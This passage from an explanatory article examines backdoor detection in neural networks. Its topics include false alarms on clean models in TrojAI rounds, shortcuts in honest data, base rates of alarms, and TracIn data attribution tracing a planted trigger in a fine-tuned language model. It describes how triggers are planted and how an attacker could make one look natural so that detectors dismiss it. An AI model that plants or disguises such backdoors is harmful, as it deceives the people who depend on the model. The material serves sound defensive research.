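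EX-RAY can confuse planted triggers with natural differences between classes. In one clean model, two classes looked so alike that almost any small change could turn one into the other. The reconstructed trigger didn't resemble the real difference between them, so EX-RAY left the model flagged. In a poisoned model, the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes differed mainly in having red or white borders, so EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural. An attacker could cause this second error deliberately by choosing a trigger that looks like part of the target class.

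Liu and colleagues also found that natural backdoors were harder to remove than planted ones. They retrained five clean and five poisoned models to ignore the reconstructed triggers, then measured how large a new trigger had to be to work. The average size rose from 19 to 97 pixels for planted backdoors but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones. NONE also removed planted backdoors more completely. A backdoor that survives repair may be natural, but ten models are too few to establish a reliable rule, and some planted backdoors also resist repair.

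### Clean models that many detectors misjudge

Reese and colleagues studied false alarms. They prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model. For each of the first 12 TrojAI rounds, they took each team's best detector and counted the clean test models that at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged as poisoned. In nine rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The highest count was 36 of 252, in round 5.

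In round 2, only 2 of the 72 clean test models were in this group, although ABS had flagged about 40% of the clean training models in the EX-RAY experiment. These figures come from different models and detectors, but they suggest that a clean model can contain a trigger-like pattern without misleading most detectors.

Several detectors might misjudge the same model by chance, so the researchers checked whether the misjudged models had anything in common. They compared each property of these models with the same property in 10,000 random groups of clean models. In round 4, the only property that stood out was strong adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. In round 5, which used text classifiers, half of the misjudged models were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used in the round.

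This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers tested many properties and counted those beyond the 95th percentile, so about one in twenty irrelevant properties would stand out by chance. Many models with the same settings also caused no trouble. The finding about adversarial training is also surprising because, according to Liu and colleagues, the organisers introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers.

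Reese and colleagues then attacked the traffic-sign models of round 11 directly. For each model, they used gradients to design patches of several sizes that would cause a consistent misclassification, starting from five random patterns each time. Their smallest patches on the signs covered 5% to 15% of the sign, as the planted polygons did.

Clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable overall, but some small patches worked unusually well on the poisoned ones. Many of the patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time exploited a planted backdoor. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong answer as that trigger. Clean and poisoned models gave similar results once such patches were excluded. The researchers conclude that natural vulnerabilities are weaker than the planted triggers, which almost always worked.

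A very reliable small trigger is therefore better evidence of poisoning than a suspicious neuron. But TrojAI's organisers built their triggers to be reliable. Real attackers may accept less reliable ones, as the weaker backdoors in agents show, so a low attack success rate doesn't rule out poisoning.

### Shortcuts in honest data

A model can also learn a misleading rule from entirely accurate data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that learns to associate sports fields with schools. Someone could exploit this to hide a military base by building a football pitch there, without touching the model's weights or training data.

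To look for such shortcuts, the researchers trained a classifier on the Functional Map of the World, a collection of over a million satellite images in about 60 categories. They then checked whether the error rate for a category depended on facts that shouldn't matter, such as the time of day. If $m$ of $n$ images with one value of an attribute are misclassified, and $m'$ of $n'$ images with another, the score is

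$$S = \frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n'}\right)}}, \qquad p=\frac mn,\quad p'=\frac{m'}{n'},\quad p^*=\frac{m+m'}{n+n'}$$

In a hypothetical example, 200 errors in 1,000 morning images and 1,600 in 4,000 others would give $S = -11.8$. A score above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be chance if the researcher makes only one comparison. The actual score for military facilities in images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 was −14.3.

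The researchers tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, but this selection alone is unlikely to produce such a large score. A more serious problem is that their method assumes the hour, the location and the type of base are independent. The hour may be related to the other two, so the score doesn't establish that the hour itself affects the model. The researchers also haven't yet tested whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

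For language models, the evidence is much thinner. According to the TrojAI report's chapter "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", very few studies exist, and the chapter's own experiments examine deliberately poisoned models instead. One experiment compares a poisoned Llama-2 model's attention with and without the trigger word in a request for help with a bank robbery. This may help explain how a planted trigger works, but it can't show how often clean language models develop similar behaviour.

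### How often an alarm is right

The value of an alarm also depends on how common poisoned models are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A company uses it to screen 10,000 downloaded models, 1% of which are poisoned.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean models | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All models | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

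Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. If half the models were poisoned, as in TrojAI's round 2 training set, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For at least half its alarms to be correct when 1% of models are poisoned, it could flag no more than about 0.9% of clean models.

By the same calculation, if 1% of models were poisoned, about 2% of the alarms from ABS with the settings used for the round 2 polygons would be correct. Adding EX-RAY would raise this to about 17%, so most alarms would still be false.

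A second detector helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If another detector with the error rates in the illustration and unrelated errors also flagged the model, the probability of poisoning would rise from 15% to 77%. But half the TrojAI teams misjudged certain clean models, which suggests that detectors may share some mistakes.

Published error rates may also not hold for new models. Reese and colleagues ran the detectors from TrojAI's second, third and fourth rounds on image classifiers from the other rounds. One team's detector, built for round 3, did well on that round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. A team from Purdue and Rutgers, whose researchers developed EX-RAY, did better over time, and some of its round 4 detectors also worked well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

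Detectors also overfitted, learning peculiarities of the models they were trained on. Three of the Purdue and Rutgers team's early entries for round 4 did very well on the training models but poorly on both sets of unseen models. Later entries did worse on the training models but better on the unseen ones. In the illustration, if the false-alarm rate doubled to 10% on unfamiliar models, only about 8% of alarms would be correct.

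### Other explanations for a suspicious neuron

A neuron that clearly causes an error could be the result of label noise, a shortcut in clean data or harmless fine-tuning rather than poisoning. An investigator can't tell which from activations, because each of these can produce a neuron that pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The investigator needs evidence about how the model was made.

| Explanation | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that points to an attack instead |
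|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Similar mistakes affect many classes, or come from one faulty labelling tool | The wrong labels all turn one class into another, and someone changed them after the annotators finished |
| A shortcut in honest data | The pattern occurs naturally in correctly labelled examples, and models trained on verified data learn it too | Identical patterns appear in examples from one contributor, with labels that contradict the content |
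| Harmless fine-tuning | The behaviour first appears after documented training intended to produce it | The behaviour appears at a stage where no recorded training explains it |

Training records show where each example came from, who labelled it and when it changed. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, narrow down when the behaviour appeared. If Monday's checkpoint reads the stop signs correctly and Tuesday's misreads them, the investigator can concentrate on the examples used in between. Comparing the model's weights with those of a clean predecessor shows what changed, but not whether the change was legitimate.

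The suspected examples themselves are often the most informative evidence. One stop sign labelled "speed limit" could be a labelling mistake, but 300 of them with the same yellow square would be hard to explain as mistakes.

Retraining without the suspected examples tests whether they produced the behaviour. If a new model trained on the remaining data still shows the behaviour, those examples weren't necessary, and a natural shortcut becomes more likely. The investigator should also retrain on the full dataset. If the behaviour doesn't appear then, the records may be incomplete, or someone may have edited the weights directly. Both tests should be repeated because training involves chance.

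### Tracing the behaviour to training examples

Investigators rarely know which examples to remove, and retraining the model once for every example would take far too long. Data attribution estimates each example's effect instead. In September 2026, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues) tested whether such estimates could find the cause of a backdoor.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. Of these, 500 came from a "Review Set", contained a note about a "calibration protocol", and had wrong answers. Another 500 came from a "Practice Set" and contained the same kind of note, but had right answers. The backdoor therefore depended on the combination of note and set, and it worked on 80.9% of attacked test questions.

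The most successful method was a version of TracIn, which adds up an example's estimated effect at several checkpoints:

$$I(z) = -\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla B(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $\ell$ is its training loss, $q$ is an attacked question, $B$ is the model's score for the attacker's answer, $\theta_t$ is the list of weights at checkpoint $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Training on $z$ moves the weights in the direction that lowers $\ell$, and the formula estimates how much that step also raises $B$. For example, if the gradient of $B$ were $(2, 1)$, the gradient of $\ell$ were $(-3, 0)$, and the learning rate were 0.1, the step would raise $B$ by about 0.6.

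Li and colleagues removed the 500 highest-ranked examples, 10% of the data, and retrained the model with the same settings. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Examples removed | Share that were poisoned | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Top 500 by TracIn, using the score for the attacker's answer | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| Top 500 by TracIn, using the loss on the whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
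| 500 at random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| All 500 poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |
| All 500 harmless examples with the note | 0% | 81.1% |

Removing the top 500 worked almost as well as removing exactly the poisoned examples, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The remaining 5% is probably ordinary mistakes. The random removal shows that training on less data was not enough to break the backdoor. The last row shows that examples can contain the trigger without causing the attack.

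Changing the training data and observing what the model learns gives better evidence of the cause than a neuron score does. Removing a neuron from a finished model shows only that the behaviour now depends on it, and that neuron may have developed through training on clean data. If removing a set of examples before training prevents the backdoor from forming, and removing a random set doesn't, the first set helped to create it.

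To use the method, an investigator still needs the training data, the checkpoints, an attacked question and the attacker's answer. The rankings became much worse when Li and colleagues used questions without the trigger, or the right answer in place of the attacker's. Most of the other attribution methods found few poisoned examples, and removing the 500 examples they ranked highest hardly weakened the attack. TracIn itself did less well on Llama-3.1-8B, where the backdoor worked only 49% of the time and 47% of the top 500 examples were poisoned. The published retraining results cover only Qwen.

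### Why the cause does not establish intent

Knowing which examples caused an error doesn't explain why they were in the dataset. Li and colleagues also simulated accidental mistakes by giving random wrong labels to 20% of the images in CIFAR-10, then used TracIn to rank the images by how much each one appeared to harm correct predictions. Of the top 10%, 83.1% had wrong labels, while in the backdoor experiment 84.3% of the top 10% were poisoned. The method finds harmful examples about equally well whether they come from an attack or an accident.

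The same is true of the retraining test. Suppose 48 recordings of trucks are labelled "car", and a network trained without them does not misread trucks. The labels caused the error, but a tired annotator, a software fault or an attacker could have produced them. To tell which, the investigator would need evidence such as access logs, file histories and other contributions from the same account.

Even proof that someone planted a trigger on purpose isn't proof of an attack. Gaperon's developers put trigger phrases into their own training text for research. An investigator could use neuron attribution, data attribution and retraining to correctly trace the model's switch to French back to those phrases, and would still be wrong to call the model sabotaged.
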